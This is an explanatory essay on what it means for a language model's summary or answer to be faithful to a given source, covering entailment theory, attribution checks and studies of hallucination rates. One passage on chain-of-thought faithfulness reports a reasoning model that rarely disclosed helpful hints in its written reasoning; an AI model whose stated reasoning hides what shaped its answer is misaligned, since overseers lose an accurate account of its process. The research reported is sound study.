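# What it means for a model to stay faithful to a source it was given

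## What does it mean to be faithful to a source?

People often give a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, a document and ask for a summary, a translation, or an answer based only on that document. Faithfulness is the relation between the text the model produces and the document. Almost everyone would call a summary that contradicts its document unfaithful. But researchers disagree about whether a summary may include a true fact from elsewhere, and about how much a reader may infer, so a sentence that counts as an error in one study can count as correct in another.

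In March 2026, hospitals in Leicester and Northamptonshire were rolling out software that captures consultations and drafts the clinical notes, summaries and letters. The rollout covers around 2.5 million outpatient appointments a year, according to Digital Health's *Accurx to supply AI-scribing tool for large-scale NHS hospital rollout* (2026). Someone who reads one of these letters later was probably not at the consultation and may have little else to rely on.

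### Source, output and claim

The source is the material the model was given, usually a text but sometimes a recording or a set of figures. The output is what the model produces from it. To check an output, researchers commonly split it into claims, single statements that a person can check one at a time. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026), a study of how models use neighbourhood data, gives the example "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit". This sentence contains three claims, and the first two could be right even if the model invented the third.

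Checking a text claim by claim requires deciding where to split it, and a careless split can change its meaning. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that a checker must not treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim.

Background knowledge is what a reader knows about the world before opening the source. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, write D for the source document, s for the sentence they are checking and E for background knowledge. E excludes knowledge of the language itself, since nobody can read the document without it. One of their examples comes from an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who became the youngest person to wear "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986. A model's summary said Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. That is a plain paraphrase only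 to a reader who already knows that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket.

### Faithful and true

An output is factually correct if it matches the world, whatever the source contains. Faithful outputs are usually also correct, because most documents people give a model are mostly right, but faithfulness and correctness conflict where the source is wrong. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics take place on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, the faithful answer is "Mars", even though they really took place in Paris.

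The second combination has happened outside the laboratory. Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published an invented article on a personal website, ranking technology reporters by skill at competitive hot dog eating and putting Germain first. Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked. Checking those answers against the web page would have found no errors, because they matched what it said.

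Perez gives each claim in a model's answer two labels, one for where it came from and one for whether it is right. The model in that study receives a "brief", a compact set of figures about the streets around one point on a map. In a made-up passage about central Paris, the figure of 8,440 residents is in the brief and correct. "Over 90 restaurants" is a misreading, since the brief lists 79. The passage also places the spot in the Marais, which fits the coordinates but isn't named in the brief, and mentions three metro stations, although the brief has nothing on transit. A test of truth alone would pass both the residents and the Marais. It would fail both the restaurants and the metro stations, even though the model misread the brief in the first case and went outside it in the second.

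Which of the two properties matters depends on the job, and people in different fields make different assumptions about it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination, the field's word for content that a model makes up or gets wrong, because it contradicts the passage. A researcher who tests general knowledge might disagree, because the reply is true.

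Their remedy is to make a test's designer declare three things beforehand: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which information takes precedence in a conflict. Each claim in an output is then judged true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false. The test measures agreement with the source if the designer makes the source the sole authority, and factual correctness if the designer picks the real world. The scheme doesn't recommend either choice, but it requires the designer to state which one they made.

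### The other use of the word

Researchers also use the word "faithfulness" in a separate line of work, which concerns a model's account of its own reasoning. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and it is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Before these models existed, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, surveyed how researchers were judging the faithfulness of explanations of a model's behaviour, and argued for treating it as a matter of degree. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for this kind of faithfulness.

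*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful hints less than 2% of the time, so someone reading its reasoning would rarely learn that it had been helped.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) distinguishes process faithfulness from context faithfulness. Process faithfulness is the match between the written reasoning and the model's actual decision process. Context faithfulness, the only one of the two that concerns a source, is the match between each written step and the documents the model received. A model can have either kind without the other. For example, it can write down its real reasoning but misread the document at every step.

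In the same study, context faithfulness and correct answers were only loosely related. Pham and colleagues had people label 437 chains of reasoning, chosen because automatic judges had disagreed about them. Of the chains with at least one step that the documents did not support, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. That figure might differ for easier cases, but a grader who checked only final answers would have missed the unsupported steps in every chain that ended correctly.

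### Distorting and adding

An output can be unfaithful by misrepresenting what is in the source or by adding something that is not there. The standard terms for these errors are intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, respectively, and they go back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020). The researchers took 500 BBC news articles, each with one single-sentence summary by a journalist and four by different models, and asked three annotators per summary to mark any words the article did not support.

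One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. A model's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". This error is intrinsic because the model wrongly combined Khan and the office, which are both in the article. Another summary called Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith". The name Nigel isn't in the article, so that error is extrinsic.

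Both extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations can be true. The journalist's own summary of the Goldsmith story correctly dated the election to 2016, but the date is an extrinsic hallucination because the article never gives the year. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of an intrinsic hallucination in which the context dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the source.

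Maynez and colleagues found intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Those rates are for systems that are long out of date. The two terms are still in use, though their meanings have drifted. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them in close to their original sense. In its example, an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying the regulator rejected it contains an intrinsic hallucination, and one that brings in Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one.

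Bang and colleagues define these terms differently. They count any mismatch with the input as intrinsic, including unsupported additions, and reserve "extrinsic" for mismatches with the model's training data, the text it learned from. Under their definitions, the "2016" in the Goldsmith summary would therefore be intrinsic instead of extrinsic.

A Swedish research team invented an eye disease, bixonimania, and posted two papers about it online. Several chatbots went on to describe the disease as real. At least one of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Under the definition in *HalluLens*, an answer is not a hallucination if some part of the model's training data supports it. So if the papers' account of the disease was in a chatbot's training data, its answer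 may not be a hallucination by that definition. The answer is still a gross distortion of the paper that contained that sentence.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the point that the choice of definition directly affects what a benchmark measures. For describing how an output relates to a source, the useful definitions are the older ones, in which "intrinsic" means distorting the source and "extrinsic" means adding to it.

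### Three standards and a doctor's letter

This way of sorting errors does not define what counts as an error. People use three standards to decide that, and often mix them without noticing.

An output is faithful under the entailment standard if every claim in it follows from the source. It is faithful under the no-addition standard if it adds nothing to what the source says, not even something true. It is faithful under the intent standard if its reader understands what the source's author meant to convey, including emphasis and doubt.

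*GRACE* accepts a step if the documents support it directly or if it is a valid deduction from them, which is close to the entailment standard. Maynez and colleagues reported in 2020 that researchers had no consensus on how to treat additions that are true but not in the source.

A short invented letter is enough to pull the three apart. A hospital doctor writes about a patient:

> Mr Ortiz's temperature was 39.4 °C on Monday. Dr Lee thinks the new antibiotic may be helping, but most of his symptoms remain. I would not discharge him before Thursday's blood test.

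Suppose a model is given this letter as its source and produces the six outputs in the table. Output D is an entire summary. Each of the others is one sentence from a longer summary that is otherwise acceptable.

| Output | Entailment standard | No-addition standard | Intent standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. His temperature was above 39 °C on Monday. | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful |
| B. He had a fever on Monday. | Disputed | Disputed | Faithful |
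| C. Antibiotics do not act on viruses. | Disputed | Unfaithful | Disputed |
| D. Dr Lee thinks the new antibiotic may be helping. (whole summary) | Faithful | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| E. The antibiotic is helping. | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| F. Keep him in hospital at least until Thursday's blood test. | Disputed | Disputed | Faithful |

Checking A requires only arithmetic, but checking B requires the medical knowledge that a temperature of 39.4 °C is a fever. The NHS's *High temperature (fever) in adults* gives 38 °C as the usual threshold, and the doctor who wrote the letter would surely agree, but the letter doesn't use the word "fever". The verdict on B depends on whether a checker may use background knowledge, much as with the green jacket.

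C is true and is stated on a CDC waiting-room poster, *Do You Need Antibiotics?*, but it isn't in the letter. A checker who allows any background knowledge will find that C "follows" from the letter, but it would follow just as well from an unrelated letter, such as one about a broken leg. Under the intent standard, one reader may take C as a harmless explanation and another as a hint that Mr Ortiz has a virus.

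D repeats the letter's own words but leaves out the remaining symptoms and the advice against discharge. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, counts omission separately from hallucination and defines it as the absence of clinically important information needed for safe care. Under this distinction, D contains no hallucination, but its omissions could still lead to a sick man being sent home.

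E omits both the "may" and Dr Lee, so one doctor's guess becomes a fact about the patient. The guess could be right, but nobody can tell from the letter. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compares consent documents written by models with ones written by physicians. It identifies the main risk in the models' versions as presenting a medically plausible inference as an established fact about the patient, without evidence specific to that patient.

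F turns the doctor's remark about what they would do into an order. Most ward staff would probably respond to both in the same way, but a strict reader will object that the doctor gave an opinion and left the decision to someone else.

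## Is it enough that every claim follows from the source?

The entailment standard is less strict than it sounds, because "follows from the source" can mean several things. A logician may deny that "He had a fever" follows from a temperature of 39.4 °C, while a nurse would think it obviously does.

Language researchers had to choose a meaning for "follows from" in the mid-2000s, when they began running competitions in Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE). A program received two short texts and had to decide whether the first implied the second. People had marked the correct answers beforehand, and they needed instructions to do so. Papers on the subject usually call the first text T (our source D) and the second H, for "hypothesis" (our claim s).

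### Definitions from logic

In *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), Korman, Mack and colleagues took each possible definition and looked for pairs of texts it gets wrong.

A first definition of "follows from" is material implication, written D ⊃ s, which fails only if the source D is true and the claim s is false. On this definition, "Albany is the capital of New York" entails "Austin is the capital of Texas" because both are true. The definition therefore tests only whether the claim is true when the source is true, and it accepts every claim when the source is false.

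Strict implication, □(D ⊃ s), requires that D could not possibly be true while s is false. This rules out the capitals example, because Texas might have chosen a different capital. But a text that contradicts itself cannot be true, so every claim follows from it. A text in which Oswego both is and is not the capital of New York would entail that El Paso is the capital of Texas. This problem could arise in ordinary work, because long documents often contain contradictions. If the minutes of a meeting gave two different dates for it, any summary of them would pass this test. The opposite problem is that claims that cannot be false, such as "El Paso is the capital of Texas or it is not", follow from every text.

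Relevant implication also requires the deduction to use everything in D. This excludes unrelated texts but still allows valid deductions of any difficulty, so a list of mathematical axioms would entail a theorem that takes a hundred steps to prove. Korman and colleagues imagine someone who asks a search engine whether every non-prime whole number above 1 is a unique product of primes, and gets a page listing the axioms of set theory. The answer follows from that page, but the user wouldn't learn it by reading the page.

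The last of the four, doxastic implication, defines entailment by belief instead of truth. D entails s if nobody could believe D without also believing s. This is too demanding. "There are Algerians in Paris" should entail "There are Algerians in France", but a person who thinks Paris is in Italy could believe the first and not the second. It is also too lax, because nobody can believe "Something is green and nothing is green", so every sentence would follow from it.

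Requiring both relevant and doxastic implication doesn't help. The Algerians example still fails, and when Korman and colleagues add the impossible sentence about green things to both the axioms and the theorem, the resulting pair wrongly passes. Nobody can believe the first text, so the belief condition holds trivially, and the axioms still imply the theorem.

### What a reader would infer

Ido Dagan and colleagues, who organised the early competitions, proposed the most widely used definition, in which D entails s if a human reading D would typically infer that s is most probably true. Nobody who reads about Oswego would infer anything about El Paso, so this definition excludes the odd cases.

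This definition also admits two kinds of inference that logical entailment excludes. One is implicature, what a speaker conveys without stating. "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" would still be true if everyone had survived, but readers infer that some died, because otherwise the writer would have said "all". The other is inference from background knowledge. In the first competition, a sentence describing Yemen as an Arab and Islamic state counted as entailing that its national language is Arabic. A state could be Arab and have no national language, but readers know that countries usually have one.

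The instructions to annotators reprinted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) require the text to "fully" entail the hypothesis, but they also accept an inference that is very probable and not quite certain. In one item, a man named Shapiro had an office in Century City, and the inference was that he worked there. He might never have gone to that office and might have worked somewhere else, but the organisers thought this so unlikely that they accepted the entailment. Poliak calls this notion fuzzier than the one in linguistics, where one sentence entails another only if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. Poliak would prefer the name "Recognizing Textual Inference".

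Korman and colleagues agree that a definition should start from readers, but they found four faults in this one and repaired them in turn.

Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" could infer "I am reading something right now". That inference comes from the act of reading, so the definition should require an inference from the text itself. This requirement also rules out output C, the remark that antibiotics do not act on viruses.

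Readers of "All your base are belong to us", a garbled line from a video game, infer that the writer is not a native speaker of English. They infer this from the line's grammar, not its meaning, so faithfulness must require an inference from what D expresses to what s expresses.

In another example, a man is enjoying a relaxing bath. It follows that he does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing, but hardly any reader would infer this because most have never heard of the condition. Korman and colleagues therefore replaced "would infer" with "would be justified in inferring".

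If John enters a raffle with a million tickets, a reader is justified in inferring that he most probably lost. But the text does not entail that he lost, because he could have won. The revised definition of entailment therefore omits "most probably". Under this definition, D entails s if, typically, a human reading D would be justified in inferring s from it, based on what both mean.

The change from "would infer" to "justified in inferring" matters for language models, which may draw correct conclusions that most readers would miss. In *X-PARADE* (2023), annotators compared paragraphs in different languages and marked which information in one was new relative to the other. According to a Spanish text, hares fight only in the mating season, which is in spring. Some annotators inferred that hares change their behaviour in spring, while others marked that statement as new. The study counts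 a statement as inferable if *someone* has reason to infer it, which is looser than requiring that a typical reader would be justified in inferring it.

Korman and colleagues' fix for the raffle case is harder to apply. They reject "John lost" because nothing in the text rules out that he won. But nothing in the text about Shapiro rules out that he works from home, so a critic could ask why the inference about Shapiro is justified outright and the one about John only as a probability. Korman and colleagues give no general rule for telling such cases apart. It is safer to write in a summary that John entered the raffle, or that his chance of winning was one in a million.

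### Inferring without believing

A reader can infer something without believing it. "The moon is made of green cheese" implies that the moon is made of cheese, and a reader can see this while knowing that both sentences are false. Korman and colleagues therefore reject a version of their definition that requires the reader to be justified in *believing* s.

Without this distinction, a checker could not accept faithful claims drawn from a false source, such as the document in which the 2024 Olympics take place on Mars.

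The distinction also helps with sources that contradict themselves. Suppose a witness testifies to being at a friend's house at 7:30 pm, and later in the same deposition to being at the gym then. Each statement follows from the transcript because the witness meant each literally. Under strict implication, every other claim would follow too, because a contradiction implies any claim.

### Readers, long chains and second thoughts

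Korman and colleagues draw three further conclusions about entailment, and each of them affects how someone should check a model's output.

Entailment depends on who is reading. "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" for a chemist, who knows that these are two names for one compound, but not for most other people. New Zealanders can infer from "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" that Rudd is from New Zealand, but many people elsewhere have never heard of the town. The full definition therefore makes entailment relative to a group of readers, G. The choice of G largely determines E, the reader's background knowledge.

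In the doctor's letter example, output B ("He had a fever on Monday") passes if G is the ward staff. It would probably also pass for most adults who measure temperature in Celsius, but someone who only knows Fahrenheit may not know whether 39.4 is high. So the people who check outputs should know roughly what the intended readers know. An annotator who doesn't know chemistry would mark the chemist's inference as unsupported.

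Entailment is also not transitive. If one text entails a second and the second entails a third, the first need not entail the third. In a long proof, every line may follow obviously from the one before, yet a reader who sees only the axioms is not justified in inferring the theorem, because they haven't seen the steps that justify it. The same could happen when one model summarises a report and another summarises the summary. Checking each step may reveal nothing wrong, even though a reader who compares the second summary with the report cannot see where a claim came from.

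Entailment is also non-monotonic: adding words to a source can cancel something that followed from it. In the children's book *The Giving Tree*, a boy cuts down a tree's trunk and sails away in a boat made from it. The text continues "And the tree was happy", and then "But not really." The first sentence alone entails that the tree was happy, but the second cancels that. Similarly, "Bill is so responsible" is praise on its own but sarcastic after a sentence about Bill forgetting to set an alarm again. A checker who compares each claim with a single matching sentence can therefore approve a claim that the next sentence cancels.

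### What an author can be held to

In *Local Textual Inference*, the linguists Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) approached the same problem by assuming that the author is trustworthy and asking what writing a given sentence commits the author to. They found three kinds of commitment that come from the language, and added shared knowledge of the world as a fourth, less clearly defined basis for inference.

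| Basis for the inference | Text | Inference | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Bill murdered John. | Bill killed John. | It holds because of what the words mean. |
| Conventional implicature | Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right. | Bush was right. | It also holds without the "didn't". |
| Conversational implicature | Some soldiers were killed. | Not all of them were. | The author can cancel it: "In fact we fear that all of them are dead." |
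| World knowledge | Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad. | Hall was in Iraq. | It needs a fact from outside the text. |

Conventional implicatures can depend on very small differences in wording. A journalist who writes "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" is committed to the claim that Ames was a successful spy, but would not be if the sentence began "According to the press". A model that swaps one phrase for the other while paraphrasing changes what the author is committed to, even though almost every word is the same.

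Zaenen and colleagues also discuss a sentence saying that the New York Times reported that "Hanssen, who sold FBI secrets to the Russians", could face the death penalty. They treat the clause about selling secrets as the writer's own commitment. In *Veridicity*, Karttunen and Zaenen add that such inserted remarks are not always the writer's direct commitments. Here, the remark might come from the newspaper.

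Conversational implicatures are less secure. "I had the time to read your paper" suggests that the speaker read it, but the speaker could continue, "but I decided to go play tennis instead". Zaenen and colleagues would still accept such inferences where the competition supplies only one sentence and nothing in it cancels them. They would exclude inferences that depend on the wider situation, as when a letter of recommendation praises only a candidate's handwriting.

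Zaenen and colleagues then argued that some of the official answers in the first competition were wrong. In one item, the text said that the White House "failed to act" on the threat from al Qaida before September 11, 2001, and the hypothesis was that it "ignored" the threat. The organisers had marked this as an entailment, but Zaenen and colleagues argued that neither sentence implies the other. A government can study a threat for months and still fail to act. Two journalists had put a different spin on the same inaction, and both versions imply at most that the White House did not act. The mistake arose because the organisers had paired sentences from different news reports about the same event, and such sentences can easily agree on the facts but judge them differently.

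In another item, a statement attributed to al Qaida "claimed" that the group had kidnapped an American in Riyadh, and the hypothesis was that a US citizen had been kidnapped there. The official answer was again "true". But assuming that an author is trustworthy doesn't mean assuming the same of everyone the author quotes, and "claimed" may be a sign of doubt. Output E makes the same mistake with Dr Lee's guess.

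The organisers had also been inconsistent about background knowledge. They expected a reader to know that "BSE" refers to a cattle disease, although it can also stand for the Bombay Stock Exchange. But they did not expect a reader to know that Nirvana's "Teen Spirit" is the song "Smells Like Teen Spirit".

### Manning's reply

The computer scientist Christopher Manning replied in a 2006 paper whose title describes textual inference as "hard to circumscribe, but you know it when you see it". According to *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022), Manning argued that standard theories of meaning are sometimes the wrong tool for the task, and that the right criterion is what a human "would be happy to infer" from a text. In his talk *Robust Textual Inference* (2006), he likewise described the task as drawing conclusions as a human would, with whatever common sense that requires.

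The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Zaenen and colleagues had themselves called it pointless to exclude facts such as Baghdad being in Iraq. They wanted the organisers to define which facts a program could use, whereas Manning was content to rely on people's judgement. Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen wrote a response to Manning, and the following year all three were on the team behind *Precision-focused Textual Inference* (Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2007). The team entered two versions of its program in the third competition, one with a strict test for entailment and one with a looser test.

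Manning later gathered evidence on how people read. In *Did It Happen?*, de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012) took 642 sentences from a collection of news reports. Earlier annotators had labelled the events in them from the wording alone, trying to ignore how reliable the speaker was. De Marneffe and colleagues instead asked ordinary readers whether they thought each event had happened or would happen, and collected ten answers per sentence. Readers tended to treat what someone "said" as certain, even though people can say false things. If a newspaper wrote that a company "said that its chairman resigned", they would usually conclude that the chairman had resigned.

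De Marneffe and colleagues warn that this may hold only for news, where most reported statements are true. Even there, the finding concerns what readers infer, which may not be what they are justified in inferring. All ten readers drew the same inference for only 26% of the sentences. A summary that drops the words "the company said" may match what most readers would have concluded, but its readers can no longer tell who vouched for the resignation.

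### "According to P, s"

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned the idea of support into a procedure for checking what models write, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). In their example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album and the system names *Wonderwall Music*. The user then asks how old Harrison was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old".

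A reply counts as attributable only if the system also supplies the source passage, which Rashkin and colleagues call P. In this example, P is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968.

The checker first decides whether the reply is understandable in its context. "The band was The Beatles" would fail, because nobody in the conversation had mentioned a band. The checker then restates the reply so that it makes sense alone: "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." Linguists call this restatement an explicature. Replacing "he" with the name isn't enough, because "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't specify when. A sentence about something that happened "over 15 years ago" can't be understood without a date, so the definition also fixes a time.

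Finally, the checker puts "According to P" in front of the restated sentence. The sentence is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm this combined statement with a chosen level of confidence. The generic hearer is an idealised reader who knows the language but has no prior information about the speaker. According to the paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although the hearer has to subtract one date from another to see it.

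Starting a claim with "according to this text" handles several of the cases that troubled Korman and colleagues. Few people would say "According to this text, John lost the raffle", however poor John's chances were, or "According to this text, I am reading something". The phrase also separates faithfulness from truth, since a person can report a text's claims without believing them. The case of the man in the bath is less clear. "According to this text, Charles does not have ablutophobia" sounds odd even though the inference is sound, so hearers might refuse to affirm it.

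Background knowledge remains a difficulty. Rashkin and colleagues describe a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. These add up to 558, but the source supports "The full run-time of 'The Lord of the Rings' trilogy is 558 minutes" only for someone who knows that these three films make up the trilogy. The generic hearer is an idealisation. In practice, annotators judge whether a claim is supported, and their judgements may differ because they know different things.

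For their own tests, Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators and had five of them judge each output. Before seeing the source, the annotators decided whether the output was understandable, because people who have the source in front of them tend to fill in what an unclear sentence leaves out. They then saw the source and judged whether it fully supported all of the information in the output, answering "no" if even one detail was unsupported.

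The instructions also told annotators to answer "no" if an output misrepresented the source through misleading wording or by "missing important context". This goes beyond entailment, because an output can mislead or omit important context even when every claim in it follows from the source. The two instructions add part of the intent standard to a procedure built on the entailment standard. For a similar reason, the annotators rated each summary as a whole. A model can change the meaning of two sentences that the source supports separately by putting them together, for instance if it reverses the order of events or leaves a "he" that now refers to the wrong person.

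### What the standard permits

If a claim follows from a source, so does any weaker version of it. For example, if Ames was a clever spy, then Ames was a spy. In the doctor's letter, output A replaces 39.4 °C with "above 39 °C" and passes under strict implication, Korman's definition and the "according to" test. "Above 30 °C" would also follow, but a nurse couldn't tell from it whether the patient was ill.

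Weakening a claim can also mislead. If 30 people died in a train accident, it is strictly true that 27 died, but readers would take that to mean exactly 27. Korman and colleagues note that the guidelines for the fifth RTE competition rejected this inference, presumably for that reason.

Shortening a sentence can strengthen it instead of weakening it, because negation reverses the effect. "Bill didn't murder John" does not entail "Bill didn't kill John". The letter contains the sentence "I would not discharge him before Thursday's blood test". If a model cuts the last four words, it leaves "I would not discharge him", a much stronger claim that doesn't follow from the original.

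Leaving out whole claims is a safer way for a model to pass. If every claim in a summary follows from the source, deleting half of them leaves only claims that follow. Under strict implication, a summary containing only the source's first sentence always passes, because a text implies each of its own statements. Even an empty summary passes, because it contains no claims. Under a definition based on readers, a copied sentence can fail if it is later retracted in the source, as with the happy tree, but most opening sentences would still pass.

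Rashkin and colleagues found this pattern when they tested summaries of 200 news articles. Of the understandable summaries from a system that only copied sentences from the article, 99.4% were rated fully attributable. The rate was 87.2% for a system that wrote its own sentences and 54.1% for the highlights that journalists had written to accompany the articles. These scores measure only whether the article supports the summary. Rashkin and colleagues leave relevance and other qualities to separate tests, so the figures are not evidence that copying makes better summaries than journalists write.

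In the example of the doctor's letter, whether output B follows from the letter depends on the definition used. B could fail under the AIS instructions, which require annotators to make no assumptions beyond what the text conveys. Output D, the summary that consists only of "Dr Lee thinks the new antibiotic may be helping", is a copied clause and follows from the letter on every definition discussed here that gives sensible answers for ordinary texts. An annotator can reject D for what it leaves out only under the instruction about missing context. That requires reading the rest of the letter and deciding which of the missing sentences mattered, which is not necessary when comparing single claims with the source.

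## May the output add something true that the source does not say?

Professional summary writers often break the no-addition standard, which forbids even true additions. In a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, 76.9% of BBC journalists' one-sentence summaries contained at least one hallucination, compared with 73.1% to 79.3% for the four systems tested.

Only 7.4% of the journalists' sentences misrepresented something in the article, though, compared with 16.9% for the system with the lowest rate. Most of their hallucinations were additions, and the layout of BBC stories explains many of them. The "summary" is the introductory sentence at the top of the page, so the text below it doesn't have to repeat a date or job title that readers have just seen.

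Maynez and colleagues then checked whether the systems' additions were true. Annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google, and a summary passed only if all three annotators called it factual. For a system first trained on a large body of general text, 6.6% of the extrinsic hallucinations were true, compared with 2.2% for a system without that training. Maynez and colleagues didn't check the journalists' sentences because they presumed those were correct.

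Even so, Maynez and colleagues favoured allowing true additions. They argued that people who summarize a document in their own words naturally draw on what they know. A good sports report shows an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience must consider what that audience knows. They accepted additions that improve the summary and are factual given the document and the relevant background knowledge. This rule also let them measure how well newer systems could bring in knowledge, which a ban on all additions would have hidden.

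However, a journalist who adds a detail has usually covered the story. The systems had learned to write in the same way from about 204,000 such introductory sentences, but they had no notes from reporting to take the details from.

### Hospital summaries

Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, uses a stricter rule, counting significant outside knowledge as unfaithful, "even if true", unless the patient's own notes entail it. A hospital-course summary is a paragraph describing a patient's stay from admission to discharge, and it is often the main document the next doctor reads.

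Doctors also break this rule. Adams ran an automatic check on a public collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital and found that the notes did not fully support 59% of the sentences in the doctors' summaries. In one, a doctor wrote that a coughing patient received Robitussin DM and Robitussin with codeine. The matching passages in the notes mention the cough but neither medicine. Adams suggests that such gaps may arise because some notes are missing from the collection, some events happen on the day of discharge, and some things never get written down. The check relies partly on shared wording, so it may also have missed some paraphrases.

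The doctor probably knew about the cough medicine. A model that has only the notes has no evidence of it, but it can learn from such examples that summaries of coughing patients tend to name a drug. Adams therefore trained a model to rewrite unsupported sentences before using them as training examples. The rewrite of this sentence kept the cough, dropped both medicines and added that the patient had been on BiPAP, a form of breathing support that the notes do mention.

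Adams dealt largely with different kinds of fact from Maynez and colleagues. Anyone can look up the year of a London mayoral election, but no reference work lists the medicines one patient took on a ward. If a summary adds a medicine, the next doctor has nothing to check it against.

### Separating additions from inventions

Many datasets for testing faithfulness never specified how much outside knowledge annotators could use. Ding and colleagues built VeriGray, a set of labelled summary sentences, to fix this. They put additions that need outside knowledge in a separate class, "Out-Dependent", and define it formally. As before, D is the source, E is background knowledge and s is the sentence. ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", ¬s means "not s", and D ∪ E means D and E together. They assume that D and E do not contradict each other.

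| Class | Condition | Example from VeriGray |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and everything in s has an equivalent in D | The flight recorder of a jet shot down on 24 November was opened in Moscow on Friday. |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but part of s has no direct equivalent in D | This is "not the first time" a city got an athletics championship without bidding. (The article mentions an earlier case.) |
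| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s | Nicklaus won the Masters six times. (The article mentions six green jackets.) |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s | A golfer tied the record with two holes-in-one. (The record was for five by all players in one day.) |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | This is McGregor's eighth title defence. (It is the opponent's.) |

Two further labels cover sentences without any facts and sentences with several readings that would fall into different classes. An earlier dataset, FaithBench, had a "benign" label for additions that a reader would find acceptable, which Ding and colleagues considered too subjective. Their own class, Out-Dependent, depends on whether the addition is verifiable, and annotators had to cite a reliable web page each time they used it. For example, one article mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary calls it the 2014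 prize. The annotators labelled this Out-Dependent because a reader has to know or look up which year was the 46th.

VeriGray contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by several models. About 74% were faithful, 15% unfaithful and 9% Out-Dependent. The models had been instructed to use only the given passage, so every Out-Dependent sentence also broke that instruction, even if it was accurate.

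GPT-5, the newest model in the study, was unfaithful in about 6% of its sentences. Another 16% were Out-Dependent or, in a few cases, ambiguous, so whether GPT-5 seems careful depends largely on whether the reader accepts true additions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had the fewest unfaithful sentences, at 3%, and the small model Qwen3-8B had the most, at 32%.

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found that almost all of the additions they checked were false. In GPT-5's summaries, correct sentences that needed outside knowledge were more than twice as common as unfaithful ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different articles and units, but the claim that additions are nearly always wrong is no longer a good argument against them.

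In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a larger and more recent study, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) examined the summaries that Google shows above search results. They collected overviews in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages that its overview cited. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims and did not address 7.0%. One unaddressed claim was that Coachella festival tickets were on sale at AXS, a ticket seller that none of the cited pages mentioned.

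Xu and colleagues didn't sort these claims into true and false, so the 7.0% may contain both Out-Dependent and fabricated ones. It may also include claims supported by pages they left out, which were on YouTube, Facebook and other social media that Google cites often.

### When the source does no work

The Out-Dependent class covers two different situations. In the golf example, the output depends on both the article, which mentions six green jackets, and the reader's knowledge of what a green jacket means. In the doctor's letter example, output C, "Antibiotics do not act on viruses", depends entirely on the reader's knowledge. Both outputs are Out-Dependent under the formal definition because D ∪ E entails them and D alone does not.

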